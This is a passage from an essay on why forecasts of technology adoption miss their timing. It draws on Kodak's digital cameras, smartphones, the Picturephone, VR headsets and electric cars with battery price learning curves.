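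Kodak's forecasts from two decades earlier mostly predicted the change too soon. Sasson's was four to eight years early by his own standard, described above. In 1981, around the time Sony announced the Mavica, one of Kodak's largest photofinishing customers asked Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether to worry about digital photography. *How Kodak Failed* (2018) describes the large study he then ran, which compared the core technologies and likely adoption curves of film and digital photography. The study concluded that digital photography could replace Kodak's film business, but that the company had roughly ten years to prepare.

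Ten years later, in 1991, American film sales had yet to peak and Kodak was selling digital cameras to newspapers for at least $20,000. Film didn't collapse until about a decade after that, but the study's estimate was closer to a minimum time to prepare, and ten years was a safe minimum.

Another Kodak forecast was more accurate. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports that as early as 1978 the company expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s. That forecast was correct more than two decades in advance. It deserves somewhat less credit, though, because a company of Kodak's size produces many forecasts and a historian looking back will notice the accurate one.

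The long-range forecasts thus tended to be too early and the short-range ones too late. There are too few to establish a rule, but the same errors would be likely when long-range forecasts are based on one or two components and short-range ones on past sales.

### Why Kodak's early start did not save it

Kodak worked on digital photography for decades, which contradicts most of the popular story that it invented the digital camera and then ignored it. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) found in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* that Kodak assigned 22 researchers to electronic sensors in 1972, before Sasson began his camera. In 1987 it introduced the broadest range of electronic still-picture equipment then on the market. Two years later, CBS News used a Kodak device to send pictures from Tiananmen Square over the telephone when the Chinese government blocked its satellite link.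 Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research between 1966 and 2006, and it had the largest share of the digital camera market in the mid-2000s.

The popular story is partly true. Managers did worry that digital products would take sales from film. Until the late 1990s, they also judged digital projects by whether they could match film's profits, and few could. Film sales kept growing through years of disappointing digital sales, which made the film business look safer than it was.

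Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, explains why digital cameras could not replace those profits. Colour film was extremely hard to make. Machines coated a plastic base moving at 300 feet a minute with up to 24 layers of chemicals at precise thicknesses, and workers had to cut and package the film in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. A digital camera consisted of parts that suppliers would sell to anyone, and a good engineer could assemble them without Kodak's century of experience. Many companies made digital cameras, and competition kept margins thin.

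The separate development of components made a practical digital camera possible, but it also left Kodak, which had built the first digital camera, with little advantage. Kodak made important sensors of its own, but electronics companies such as Sony could spread their costs over video cameras and other products.

Americans spent roughly $8 billion to $12 billion on film, processing and prints in 2000, assuming $10 to $15 a roll, and most of them would need more film the next year. The 18.2 million digital cameras they bought in 2004 cost about $5 billion, assuming a typical one had 3.5 megapixels and sold at that year's average price for that resolution. Dozens of manufacturers and retailers shared that money, and digital camera owners had no film to buy afterwards.

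The film business was also hard to shrink. Kodak made film in wide rolls, and Shih recalls that annual sales of one type fell below a single production batch. Smaller batches would have raised the cost per roll, but dropping a product pushed its users towards digital cameras. Film for cinemas covered much of the factories' fixed costs until cinemas went digital too.

Shih concedes that Kodak's managers made one large mistake in not fully recognising how badly digital photography would affect printing. TWICE reports that the share of digital camera households that made prints fell from 65.5% in 2006 to 60% in 2007. Kodak then spent heavily on inkjet printers, a market where Hewlett-Packard, Canon and Epson were well established, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

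Fujifilm faced the same collapse and survived, partly by using its chemical expertise in other industries. Kodak had tried something similar in 1988, when it bought the pharmaceutical company Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion. But the debt from the purchase made it hard to keep investing, and Kodak sold the business in 1994. A better strategy might have saved Kodak, though probably not its profits from consumer photography.

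Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he is partly defending his own record. Vinokurova and Kapoor relied heavily on interviews with 27 Kodak decision-makers, who had spent an average of 24 years there, but checked the accounts against company documents. Independent evidence supports the argument that margins were thin. The price per megapixel fell by 31% in a single year, and by early 2007 Canon, Sony and Nikon were each outselling Kodak in American shops.

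### From cameras to camera phones

Digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in the United States in 2003, and worldwide shipments of digital cameras peaked only seven years later, in 2010. A different kind of image sensor helped end the boom. Early digital cameras used sensors called CCDs, which needed specialised production lines, several voltages and extra control chips. In the early 1990s Eric Fossum and his colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who wanted smaller cameras for spacecraft, developed a sensor that could be made with CMOS, the standard process for making processors and memory chips.

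In Fossum's design, every pixel has its own amplifier, so circuits can read each pixel in place instead of moving its charge across the chip as a CCD does. This uses far less power, and the circuits that control the sensor and digitize its signals can go on the same chip. Early CMOS sensors produced noisier pictures than good CCDs, but in a phone the noise mattered less than size, power and price.

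A phone already had a battery, a processor, memory and a screen, and its owner had already paid for them. Adding a camera required little more than a sensor and a lens. The phone could also send pictures without a computer. Phones, which people carried for another reason, now had nearly everything that Sasson's camera had lacked, and the camera became one of their components.

PetaPixel's *Back Where We Started* says that the first phone with a built-in digital camera was Sharp's J-SH04, released in 2000, and that phones were outselling compact cameras by 2003. But camera shipments kept rising for most of the decade. In 2004 only 11% of American households had a camera phone, according to Reviewed, and the Photo Marketing Association saw no direct competition yet, though it expected phones to compete with low-end digital cameras soon. IDC forecast in TWICE that digital cameras and camera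 phones together would overtake film cameras by 2007, with phones accounting for most of the growth.

The value of camera shipments peaked in 2008, two years before the number of cameras shipped did. By 2010 the value had fallen 25%, so manufacturers were selling more cameras for less money, much as Kodak's managers had feared.

Shipments fell after 2010. According to Statista, they reached 15.2 million in 2019, the fewest since 2001, so the fall from the peak took about as long as the rise from that level. Statista's figures also show that shipments of cameras with built-in lenses, the kind most casual photographers used, fell 98%, from almost 109 million in 2010 to 1.7 million in 2023. Shipments of cameras with interchangeable lenses only halved, from about 12 million to 6 million. This difference is better evidence that phones were responsible than the timing alone, because a general loss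 of interest in photography or a weak economy would probably have hurt both kinds similarly.

Many people stopped buying new cameras but kept their old ones. PetaPixel's *The Rise and Crash of the Camera Industry in One Chart* (2024) cites a Japanese government survey in which 48.6% of households still reported owning a digital camera. Shipments have recovered slightly, mostly because of demand for better cameras. They reached 9.44 million in 2025, about one-thirteenth of the 2010 total, and Digital Camera World's *Halfway through 2026, the latest numbers from Japan* (2026) reports that shipments in the first half of 2026 were 0.5% higher than a year earlier.

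## Smartphones, video calls and virtual reality headsets

Smartphones were on sale long before they displaced compact cameras. IBM and BellSouth, an American telephone company, began selling a touchscreen phone called the Simon in 1994, thirteen years before the iPhone. AT&T started a commercial video call service in 1970, forty years before Apple added video calling to the iPhone. Virtual reality (VR) headsets, which surround the wearer with a computer-generated scene that shifts as the head turns, now contain many of the same parts as a phone, but most people still don't own one.

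### Thirteen years from the Simon to the iPhone

The Simon combined a mobile phone, personal organiser, fax machine and pager. It was the first smartphone and was unsuccessful, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM/BellSouth Simon Personal Communicator*. It worked only on a network covering 15 states, and BellSouth stopped selling it in February 1995, according to *The IBM Simon Personal Communicator, the First Smartphone, Introduced*. Gizmodo's *Simon the original smartphone turns 20 today* reports that BellSouth cut the price from $900 to $600 but sold only 50,000.

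The table compares the Simon with the first iPhone. The Simon's figures come from the museum, Gizmodo, NDTV's *World's First Smartphone 'Simon' Turns 20* and PhoneArena's *Did you know*. The iPhone's figures come from Apple's specifications and from engineers who took early models apart.

| | IBM Simon, 1994 | iPhone, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 16 MHz | 412 MHz |
| Working memory | 1 MB | 128 MB |
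| Storage | 1 MB | 4 or 8 GB |
| Screen | 293 × 160 pixels, black and white | 480 × 320 pixels, colour |
| Mobile data, bits per second | 2,400 | Roughly 200,000 |
| Talk time | 30 to 60 minutes | Up to 8 hours |
| Weight | 510 grams | 135 grams |
| Price with a contract | $899 | $499 or $599 |

Between the Simon and the iPhone, storage improved most, by a factor of at least 4,000, or a doubling about every 13 months. Digital cameras and music players had created much of the demand that made flash memory cheap. Talk time rose at least eightfold, even though the iPhone weighed about a quarter as much. Batteries improve slowly, so more efficient chips and radios probably account for most of that increase. The Simon's screen responded to pressure and could be used with a stylus, while the iPhone's sensed the electrical effect of a fingertip, as laptop touchpads had done since the mid-1990s.

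Mobile data was the iPhone's weakest component. Apple used a second-generation network although faster third-generation ones already existed, and owners relied on Wi-Fi at home and at work.

General Magic had much the same idea as IBM. Former Apple engineers founded the company around 1990 to make software for small touchscreen communicators, and Sony began selling one, the Magic Link, in 1994. The Magic Link had to be plugged into a telephone socket to send a message. The product failed, but one of General Magic's engineers, Tony Fadell, later oversaw the hardware of the first iPhones, and another, Andy Rubin, co-founded Android, whose software runs most other smartphones. By then, both the engineers and the component makers had learned a lot.

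Apple's rivals could buy the same improved components, so these can't explain why Apple in particular succeeded. Nokia's N95, released in 2007 like the iPhone, had faster mobile data, a better camera and satellite navigation. Apple designed the iPhone's hardware and software together for touch control, and its browser showed ordinary web pages that users could enlarge with two fingers. Even so, Apple sold fewer than 4 million of the roughly 122 million smartphones that the research firm Gartner counted worldwide in 2007.

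At first only Apple could write programs for the iPhone. The App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 programs from other developers, which complemented the phone as home computers had complemented digital cameras. They also created feedback, since more owners attracted more developers, whose programs attracted more owners. Apple sold 11.6 million iPhones in the year to September 2008 and 40 million in the year to September 2010. The store's share of that growth is hard to estimate, because in the week it opened Apple also introduced a 3G model that cost $199 with a contract, half the price of its predecessor.

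Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* describes the promise of smartphones as having materialised almost overnight. It quotes someone who had expected them to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until adoption suddenly soared. Worldwide sales grew quickly, by about 41% a year, to 968 million in 2013 by Gartner's count. But ownership spread more gradually. Pew Research Center surveys found that 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and 81% in 2019. A logistic curve through those two figures rises from 10% to 90% in about 17 years, somewhat longer than the household estimate for digital cameras.

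### The Picturephone

AT&T demonstrated a video telephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair, with a link to Disneyland in California. Nearly 700 people answered a survey after trying it, and 45% said they saw a need for one at home, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*. The company opened public booths in three cities the same year and charged $16 to $27 for a three-minute call.

AT&T opened a Picturephone video call service for offices and homes in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970. The mayor had made the first call the day before, to the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was about a block away (Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*). A set cost $160 a month (roughly $950 in recent money), plus a per-minute charge. AT&T expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s, according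 to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*.

A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephone sets. Chicago's total peaked at 453 in early 1973, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*. AT&T gave up its plans for a nationwide service that year. Gizmodo's *A brief history of the videophone that almost was* (2013) reports 100 subscribers nationwide in 1973 and nine by 1977. Both counts could be right, since one subscriber could lease several sets. By one estimate, AT&T spent $500 million on development between 1966 and 1973.

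The price was high partly because pictures took up so much network capacity. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile, and the picture used about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice. The caller saw a black-and-white image of 250 lines, about half as many as a television, on a screen about five inches square, and the service did not cover long-distance calls.

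A Picturephone was also useless unless the other person had one. Historic Pittsburgh reports that the service started with 38 sets at eight companies, an average of fewer than five each. A typical user could therefore reach about 33 sets at other companies, all in the same city. In Cabral's model of adoption with network effects, adoption of such a product can stay low even if most people would gladly use it once everyone else did.

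### Whether people wanted to be seen

Many observers concluded that people didn't want the Picturephone. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll argued that its failure had little to do with technology or cost. Noll, who had done market research at AT&T, thought that seeing the other person added little to a telephone call and made it worse for some users. Invention & Technology came to the same conclusion in the early 2000s, noting that one of the Picturephone's main selling points was how easily the user could turn it off. In *And now this* (2015), Hochheiser lists the cost and the shortage of other users among the explanations for the failure, but calls general dislike the most damning.

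Some evidence supported them. *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992) cites AT&T tests in which people let a videophone ring 11 times on average before answering. They used the time to fix their hair, adjust their clothes and tidy their desks.

The same report has evidence that price and quality mattered more than Noll allowed. It cites a survey by the Yankee Group, a research firm, in which 34% of Americans were interested in owning a videophone but would not pay more than $225. AT&T's new VideoPhone 2500 cost $1,499. The company cut the price to $999 the following year, still more than four times what those people would pay, and gave up by 1995, according to Digital Trends.

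The VideoPhone 2500 worked on an ordinary telephone line, which solved the wiring problem of 1970 but greatly reduced picture quality. It sent 19,200 bits a second and showed up to ten pictures a second, each of 112 × 128 pixels. Even if the picture had used all those bits, at ten pictures a second there would have been only one bit for every seven or eight pixels. At its sharpest setting, the device showed only two pictures a second. According to Ackerman and colleagues, television quality required 10 million bits a second, more than 500 times what the device could send.

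So AT&T had tried a moderately clear picture at a very high price and a poor picture at a high price. Neither attempt could show whether people would make clear, nearly free video calls. In *Prospects for video telephony*, Kraut and Fish (1995) objected that Noll had overstated the failure. They noted that compression, costs and data transmission were improving, and expected people at home to use video mainly for routine social calls.

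Laptops and phones acquired cameras for other reasons, broadband spread because people wanted the web, and software such as Skype then made video calls free. *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (Knight, 2020) gives the iPhone 4 of 2010 as an early large-scale success. Nobody had to buy a videophone, which removed the cost and most of the network problem. Nearly half of the experts whom Ackerman and colleagues surveyed had predicted that computers with video would become more common than videophones. However, most of the experts also thought, wrongly, that compression had little room left to improve.

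The sceptics were partly right about how people would use video calls. In 2013, when most of the components had been ready for several years, Gizmodo still described the calls as occasional, made to relatives on a holiday or to a new employer in another city. People probably do dislike being seen without warning, and arranging a call in advance avoids that.

### What the pandemic added

Zoom, a video-meeting company, reported about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, counting a person once for each meeting they joined. Participation rose about thirtyfold in four months, although no component improved that much. Harrison, a computer scientist whom Young interviewed, attributed the surge to a sudden need across society for a technology that people already knew.

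The pandemic removed the main alternative to video calls, which was meeting in person. It made people switch at the same time, so an employee no longer had to persuade colleagues one by one, and employers could require everyone to use the same software. It also made it normal to be seen at home.

Cabral's model gives one way to separate these effects. Use should have fallen back after lockdowns ended if they had only raised the value of video calls for a while, but much of it should have remained if the pandemic had moved people from a low stable level of adoption to a high one. Zoom's revenue rose from $623 million in the year to January 2020 to $4.1 billion two years later, and it kept growing slowly after offices reopened. This fits a lasting move to the higher level, but revenue isn't the same as use, and it stayed high partly because many people continued to work from home.

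The components still mattered, because only a few hundred Picturephones would have been available in a 1975 lockdown. But the components had been good enough for video calls for years before most offices made such calls every day, and nobody could have predicted from the price of cameras or bandwidth that this change would come in 2020.

### Virtual reality after cheap phone screens

A VR headset holds a small screen a few centimetres from the eyes, behind lenses that make it fill most of the view. Sensors track the wearer's head, and a computer has to redraw the scene fast enough to avoid a noticeable delay, which can cause nausea. Jaron Lanier, who sold headsets and gloves in the 1980s, says in an interview quoted in *Timing Technology* that companies spent very large sums on consumer versions and failed because of the costs of sensors, displays and especially batteries.

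Phone makers then made small, sharp screens and motion sensors cheap. In 2012 Palmer Luckey's company, Oculus, raised $2.4 million from the public for the Rift headset, offering a version for developers at about $300. The headset used a tablet-sized screen and simple lenses that badly distorted the picture. Cheap processing let software correct this by first distorting the picture in the opposite direction, so the headset didn't need expensive lenses. Facebook, now Meta, bought the company for about $2.3 billion in 2014.

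Luckey thinks the parts for the Rift were ready before anyone noticed. He says someone could have built it for a few thousand dollars in mid-to-late 2007 and for about $500 in mid-2008. These figures are probably imprecise, since few electronic parts get that much cheaper in a year, but a four-year gap between ready parts and a product is unremarkable. Luckey suggests that nobody noticed partly because VR researchers, who had known for decades that headsets were too heavy, slow and expensive, had little reason to publish a paper advising the world to wait 20 years.

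Later headsets offered more for the price. Meta's Quest 2, released in 2020 for $299, needed no separate computer and used built-in cameras to track the wearer's position. According to The Verge, Meta sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets of all models in the almost four years to early 2023. Apple sold about as many iPhones in its 2009 financial year alone.

The financial results have been poor. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses, had revenue of about $2.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $19.2 billion. It lost more than $80 billion from 2020 to 2025, some of it on glasses and long-term research. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's jobs and closed several studios that made VR games. Apple's Vision Pro went on sale in February 2024 for $3,499, and IDC estimates that Apple sold about 390,000 units that year.

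A component may still be missing. The Vision Pro had excellent screens, but it weighed more than 600 grams even with its battery in a separate pack. The Quest 2 weighed about 500 grams and ran for two or three hours on a charge. No company has yet sold a headset that is light, sharp and cheap, and people may be waiting for one they can wear all afternoon.

The main evidence that demand is missing is how owners behave. The Verge reported in 2023 that a Meta executive had told staff that recent Quest buyers were less enthusiastic than earlier ones. By Cabral's usage test, that fits a pure threshold mechanism better than the strong network effects Meta hoped for. Most people who buy game consoles can also afford a $299 headset. This evidence isn't conclusive, but weak demand seems at least as likely an explanation as a missing component, except in games and training.

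### Foreseeing what but not when

Branwen starts from Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the Media Lab, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reading it decades later, he found its predictions about networks and pocket devices remarkably accurate, yet few of the people in the book became rich from those ideas. He concludes that forecasters often see what is possible and desirable but cannot tell when the last bottleneck will clear, and that their timing is typically off by years or more.

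Anyone who waits until an idea clearly works will miss the best opportunity, because many people can see a good idea and someone is always trying it. Success therefore goes to whoever happens to try at the right moment. Even an investor who knows the outcome may not profit, because the winning company may not exist yet or may not sell shares. Branwen mentions that 272 companies made cars in 1909 and three eventually dominated the industry.

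He thinks society can still use such forecasts by retrying failed ideas from time to time. He compares this to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It picks each option with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best. After a run of failures, the method picks an option less often but never rules it out, which is useful when a cheaper component can turn a bad idea into a good one.

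Smartphones fit the argument well. General Magic correctly predicted the product in some detail but expected it more than a decade too early. Video calls fit too, since AT&T forecast a million users by 1980, about 30 years too early. But AT&T was right only about the general idea, and a general prediction is more likely to come true eventually than a detailed one. The company expected millions of special telephones, whereas people got a free program on devices they had bought for other purposes.

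VR is a harder case. Branwen presents the Rift as the attempt that finally came at the right time. The timing worked for Luckey, who sold his company, but the evidence that it worked for users is much weaker so far. A believer can always reply that the right time has not arrived, because the argument includes no date by which a product must succeed or count as a failure. Branwen's examples also come mostly from ideas that later succeeded. He discusses survivorship bias among companies, but the same bias affects ideas. A fair test would need a list of everything that forecasters promised in a given year, such as 1988, including the ideas that never attracted demand.

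### Telling a product that is early from one that few people want

In 1975 the smartphone did not exist and the videophone had failed. Nobody could have known from the videophone's sales that people would one day make video calls routinely. A product may sell badly because a component it needs is not yet available or because few people want it. In either case, it can attract enthusiasts, large investments and confident explanations of its failure.

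Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows that such a failure is weak evidence about whether people will eventually want the product. Suppose there is an even chance that people will want a product once its parts improve, and that otherwise few people ever will. While the parts are inadequate, a wanted product fails 98% of the time and an unwanted one always fails. A failure then lowers the chance that people will eventually want the product from 50% to 49.5%. If the parts are good enough that a wanted product fails only 40% of the time, while an unwanted one still always fails, a failure lowers the chance to 29%.

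By this reasoning, the 33 sets in Pittsburgh were almost no evidence about whether people wanted to see each other, and the VR failures of the 1990s were little evidence about VR. The Quest 2 is better evidence because it was cheap and worked reasonably well. How much better depends on whether its weight and comfort were already good enough, which is disputed.

A few unusual users can be a sign of wider demand. Around 2000, when internet video was still poor, Invention & Technology dismissed it as a niche product popular with homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley. Those expatriates put up with the bad picture because they had more to gain than most people. But millions of others also had relatives far away and a milder need for the same product, so the niche pointed to a larger market. Keen VR gamers may be a similar sign, or they may just like something that most people don't. A $300 headset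 as light as a pair of glasses would be a much better test, especially if researchers could see how many owners still used it after a year.

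## Electric cars and the price of batteries

An electric car needs a battery that stores enough energy at a reasonable weight and price. Engineers have known for more than a century that the battery was the car's weak point, and researchers have good records of battery prices since 1991. This makes the electric car a fair test of whether the price of one component can predict a tipping point. Batteries became cheaper fairly steadily everywhere, yet in 2025 about 55% of new cars in China were electric, compared with only about 10% in the United States.

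### Lead-acid cars

In 1900 American manufacturers built 1,575 electric cars, 1,681 steam cars and only 936 with petrol engines. Electric cars were quiet and started at once, while the driver of a petrol car had to turn a heavy crank. Their lead-acid batteries gave them a range of perhaps 50 or 60 km. That was enough in a city, but few houses in the countryside had electricity for recharging, while any shop could sell petrol in cans.

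Petrol stores about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram, and a lead-acid battery of the time stored perhaps 20. An engine that wasted nine-tenths of its fuel still got about 60 times as much work from a kilogram of petrol as a kilogram of battery could supply. Petrol cars then became cheaper and easier to use. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s. In 1912 Cadillac replaced the hand crank with an electric starter, which needed only a small motor and a lead-acid battery.

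General Motors tried again in the 1990s, after California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their 1998 sales there zero-emission cars. In December 1996 it began leasing a two-seater called the EV1. The first version's lead-acid batteries weighed about 530 kg, more than a third of the car's weight, but held only roughly as much energy as two litres of petrol. They gave the car a range of around 110 to 160 km. Nickel-metal hydride batteries increased the range in 1999, but California had relaxed its rule by then and GM stopped production after about 1,100 cars. It later took them back and crushed most of them, although some drivers had asked to buy theirs. GM blamed weak demand. But as with the Picturephone, the failure of a version with such an inadequate component is little evidence about demand for a better one.

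### From camcorders to cars

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, usually one of carbon and one of a metal compound, with a liquid between them that lets lithium ions through but blocks electrons. Charging the cell drives ions out of the metal compound and into the carbon. When the cell is in use, the ions return through the liquid, and the electrons have to travel through the device, powering it. Lithium is light, and a typical cell supplies about 3.7 volts, three times as much as a nickel-cadmium cell, so a lithium-ion cell stores a lot of energy for its weight.

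Sony began selling these cells in 1991 for portable electronics, starting with camcorders. They cost about $7,500 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), but a camcorder needed only about a hundredth of a kWh, or $75 worth. A small electric car such as the Nissan Leaf needs 40 kWh. Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97% in the last three decades* (2021) calculates that the Leaf's battery alone would have cost $300,000 in 1991. Sales of phones and laptops paid for most of the early improvement. The energy that cells could store per litre also rose, from 200 watt-hours in 1991 to more than 700.

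Tesla put 6,831 cells of a type used in laptops into the Roadster, a sports car it began delivering in 2008. The battery pack stored 53 kWh, about three times as much as the EV1's lead-acid pack, and weighed somewhat less. It gave the car a range of about 390 km. Battery weight was no longer a serious obstacle, but the Roadster cost around $100,000, and mass adoption now depended mainly on cheaper batteries.

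### How well learning curves predict battery prices

Ziegler and Trancik's *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020) reconciles 25 series of cell prices and finds that the price per kilowatt-hour fell about 97% between 1991 and 2018, to $181. bne IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (2026) reports an extension of this series in 2024 dollars, with the price falling from $9,200 in 1991 to $78 in 2024.

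Carmakers buy or build battery packs, which combine many cells with a casing and electronics. The research firm BloombergNEF surveys pack prices every year. According to its head of clean transport, McKerracher, the average price fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year.

A learning curve relates a technology's unit cost to the total amount that manufacturers have ever produced:

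cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b).

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the saving per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). Ziegler and Trancik estimate a learning rate of 18.9% for lithium-ion cells between 1992 and 2016, which makes b about 0.30.

For example, the price had to fall by 59% to get from $181 in 2018 to $75, a threshold they discuss. If the price falls by 18.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, that takes 4.2 doublings, or about 18 times the cumulative output of 2018. The price would reach $75 in 2026 if cumulative output doubled every two years, or in about 2031 if it doubled every three.

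The price reached that level before either date. The 2024 figure of $78 is about $64 in 2018 dollars. At a learning rate of 18.9%, cumulative output would have had to grow to 31 times its 2018 level within six years for the price to fall to $64, and production almost certainly did not grow that fast. Part of the difference may come from changes in the underlying data, and part probably comes from profit margins, which a curve fitted to prices cannot separate from costs. McKerracher attributes the 2025 fall in Chinese prices to cheaper materials, overcapacity, intense competition and a preference for lithium iron phosphate cells, a cheaper type without nickel or cobalt.

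The estimated learning rate also depends on which data researchers use. Earlier studies estimated it at anywhere from 14% to 30%, and simple extrapolations from their data implied that prices would reach $75 as early as 2009 or as late as 2027. Even with a single data series, Ziegler and Trancik got a wide range of rates by changing the first and last years.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, use a version of the curve that gives a range of likely costs. They describe tests in which researchers forecast up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at the time. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. In a separate test on batteries, most later prices fell within the 95% range.

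This is a good record, but the battery test used manufacturers' actual later output. A real forecaster would have had to predict that output too, which depends partly on how many people buy electric cars. Forecasts based on time alone, like Sasson's from Moore's law, were about as accurate, because the output of improving technologies tends to grow at a steady percentage rate. Way and colleagues also note that the cost of most technologies stays roughly constant after inflation. The curve is useful only for the minority that do get cheaper, and in 1991 nobody had the data to show that lithium-ion cells were among them.

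Prices can also rise. BloombergNEF forecast an average of $105 for 2026, according to Club of Mozambique's *Why global battery prices are expected to drop again in 2026* (2025). *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF's 2026 survey found an average of $117, a 5% increase after inflation and only the second annual increase since 2010. Demand from other industries had earlier made batteries cheap enough for cars, but demand for batteries that store electricity for power grids and data centres contributed to this increase, as did tariffs. Battery makers and carmakers in the United States have moved some production from car batteries to storage.

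### Forecasts from the 2010s

Most forecasters in the early 2010s expected battery prices to fall more slowly than they did. Nykvist and Nilsson (2015), in *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles*, examined more than 80 estimates and found that the cost of a pack had fallen from over $1,000 per kWh in 2007 to about $410 in 2014. Leading manufacturers' costs were already about $300. In Sustainability Matters' *Battery costs drop even faster as electric car sales continue to rise*, researchers acknowledge that they had not expected costs to reach $410 until 2018 or $300 until 2022. Nykvist and Nilsson's figures were uncertain because, as Carbon Brief's *Electric vehicle batteries 'already cheaper than 2020 projections'* points out, the data were sparse and companies might hide high costs or sell batteries at a loss.

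Predicting how far battery prices had to fall for electric cars to match petrol cars on price was harder than predicting the battery prices themselves. *EV Battery Costs Already ‘Probably’ Cheaper Than 2020 Projections* (Evans, 2015) reports that in 2013 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that electric cars could cost the same as petrol cars by 2020, with batteries at $300 per kWh. Leading manufacturers reached $300 about six years early, but electric cars remained more expensive. Analysts later settled on $100 as the milestone. e15's *Nelítostná konkurence. Číňané ukusují z výrobních nákladů baterií* reports that the average electric-car pack cost less than $100 per kWh in 2024 and 2025. It also reports that electric cars had reached price parity with petrol cars in China, while batteries in Europe and North America still cost about 50% more than in China.

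For a 60 kWh pack, the difference between $300 and $100 per kWh is $12,000. The threshold moved partly because carmakers used cheaper batteries to build larger cars with longer ranges. IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that the average battery-powered car in Germany would have cost about 20% less in 2025 without the shift since 2021 to sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and other larger models. The IEA underestimated both how fast battery prices would fall and how far they had to fall. As with Sasson, the two errors partly cancelled out, so its 2020 date was less wrong than its price forecast. In China, about half of the battery-powered cars sold in 2021 were cheaper than their petrol equivalents.

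Forecasts of electric car sales missed in both directions.

| Forecast or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn, head of Renault and Nissan, around 2010: 10% of new cars worldwide in 2020 | About 4% |
| US government goal, 2011: 1 million electric cars on American roads by 2015 | One million sold by 2018 |
| Bloomberg New Energy Finance, 2016: 35% of new cars worldwide in 2040 | 25% in 2025 |
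| Bloomberg Green, 2022: 25% of new American cars by the end of 2025 | About 10% in 2025 |

Ghosn had electric cars to sell, and the American figure was a political goal, so both were likely to be optimistic. The forecast for 2040 now looks much too slow. The pattern for digital cameras was the reverse, so the length of a forecast is not a reliable guide to whether it will prove too fast or too slow.

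Bloomberg Green based its forecast on adoption curves instead of battery prices. It treated 5% of new car sales as a tipping point, after which the share could reach 25% within four years, as Kelley Blue Book's *Electric Cars Pass 5% of New Sales in 23 Countries* explains. The United States crossed the 5% line in 2022, after 18 other countries. Fortune (2023) postponed the date for 25% to 2026, but the share was only 6–7% in the last quarter of 2025. The comparable share was even lower, because the 6–7% includes plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, while the 5% line counted only fully electric cars. The rule was based on countries where electric car sales had already risen quickly, and many of them supported electric cars more consistently than the United States did.

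### Similar cells, different countries

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up 25% of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. According to the IEA, the share was almost 55% in China, 28% in Europe and just under 10% in the United States. In the first half of 2026 the world share was 24%, and the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) forecasts 29% for the whole year, with China above 60%. Cars last a long time, so only about 5% of those on the road in 2025 were electric.

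Battery prices explain some of these differences. In 2026 the average pack cost $88 per kWh in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America. For a 60 kWh pack, the gap between North America and China is about $3,400. The average battery-powered SUV in the United States cost nearly 25% more than a petrol one in 2025, or roughly $10,000 more on a $40,000 car. The battery gap might account for a third of that premium. Battery prices cannot explain why electric cars had a 97% share in Norway and 28% in Europe as a whole.

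The price of the whole car is not a reliable guide either. The table uses the IEA's figures for 2025, except for Thailand, which reached parity in 2024.

| Country | Extra price of a battery-powered car | Electric share of new cars |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | None | Nearly 25% |
| Mexico | Almost none | Over 7% |
| Türkiye | About 10% | Over 20% |
| Brazil | Just under 15% | 9% |
| Germany | About 20% | About 30% |
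| Indonesia | About 40% | 15% |
| Malaysia | About 100% | About 7% |

Without Malaysia, the two columns have no visible relationship. The comparison is rough because the average electric car may be larger or smaller than the average petrol car, and the shares include plug-in hybrids while the prices do not. Still, a forecaster who knew only these prices would have ranked the countries badly. How much buyers will pay also depends on their fuel costs, driving habits and where they can charge.

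Taxes and subsidies had large effects on electric car sales in some countries. Norway exempts much of an electric car's price from value-added tax and waives most of its registration tax. In Türkiye, where the registration tax was 10% for battery-powered cars and 45–80% for conventional ones, the electric share of car sales rose from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025. Removing support can reverse the growth. Electric car sales in New Zealand fell 70% in 2024 after the government ended its discount, and they did not recover the next year.

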